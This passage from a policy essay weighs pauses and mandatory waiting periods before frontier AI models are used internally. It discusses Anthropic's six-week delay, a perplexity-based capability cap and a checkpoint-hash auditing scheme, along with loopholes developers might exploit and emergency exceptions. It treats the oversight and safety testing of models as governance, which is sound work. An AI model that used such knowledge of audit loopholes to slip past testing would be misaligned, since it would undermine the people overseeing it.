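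The delay will probably barely slow AI progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and makes up for some of the lost time. But Anthropic's stated aim was to improve security and alignment before training, and six weeks of work could improve both even if the rest of its research hardly slowed.

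In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, a six-week delay could use up much of Anthropic's lead over a US rival but only a small part of its lead over China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the lead over China leaves room for more caution than Amodei proposes. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, so it would probably require an international agreement.

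Each company would lose less by waiting if developers shared a limit. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass a common level of capability until they can monitor models better. He would base the limit partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he did not give a first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Companies measure perplexity on different data, as Exame notes, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining score. A company's models could therefore become more dangerous without exceeding the perplexity limit.

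### A fixed wait before internal use

A simpler rule would make every new model wait for a set number of days. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggested a legal minimum of ten days at first, perhaps rising to 90. It would work as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints. It sends an auditor a *hash* of each one it may want to use, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights.
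2. For the waiting period, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety tests. It may continue to train it.
3. After the period ends, the developer may use the checkpoint for other internal work.

The wait applies once a model family becomes substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer can't avoid it by increasing capability in small steps. Very weak models are exempt.

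Amodei proposes a narrower version, in which US law would bar companies, for the first 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Its employees may still use the model for safety, alignment and security research during the wait. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which research qualifies.

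A fixed period is easier to enforce than a judgement about safety, and a manager in a hurry can't shorten it. But it is the same length for dangerous and harmless models. The table uses the earlier example, with a loss of 5 units for each week of delay, and adds the remaining harm to the loss from waiting (own calculation).

| Expected harm at the start | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days | Best wait |
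|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 100 | 71 | 55 | 68 | 52 |
| 10 units | 10 | 16 | 44 | 65 | 10 |

A 60-day wait is nearly ideal for the dangerous model but more than quadruples the total cost for the harmless one, so it makes sense to limit the rule to models substantially more capable than their predecessors.

The table assumes that reviewers work throughout the wait, but the days can pass without anyone testing. Ten days contain at most eight working days, so a review of four reviewer-weeks would need at least three people (own calculation). If a developer registers several checkpoints at once, most of them could complete the wait without a proper review. annawang mentions an alternative, which is to wait until the developer has met some condition. Requiring both a minimum number of days and a minimum amount of completed review would prevent a checkpoint from being released just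 because enough days had passed.

Short waits slow AI progress only modestly, because researchers can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Both are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in his first essay.

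In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton would instead allow companies to use only publicly released models for their own research. The public could then see how capable the models behind that research were. But a company that wanted to use a new model internally would have a reason to release it sooner, and a rushed public release could do more harm than a few weeks of internal use.

Any fixed wait also needs an exception for emergencies. For example, a harmful model may already be causing damage when its developer finishes training a corrected version that could counter it. Under annawang's proposal, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint, only to respond to that incident. A standards or legislative body would then confirm or revoke the permission. These limits make it harder for a developer to call ordinary work urgent.

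The corrected model could have flaws of its own, so the auditor can justify early use only if skipping the tests adds less expected harm than waiting would. If the incident does 10 units of harm a week, a ten-day wait allows about 14 units of harm and a 90-day wait about 129 (own calculation). As the waiting period grows, developers will have good reason to ask for the exception more often, and the auditor will need reviewers who can test an emergency model within days.
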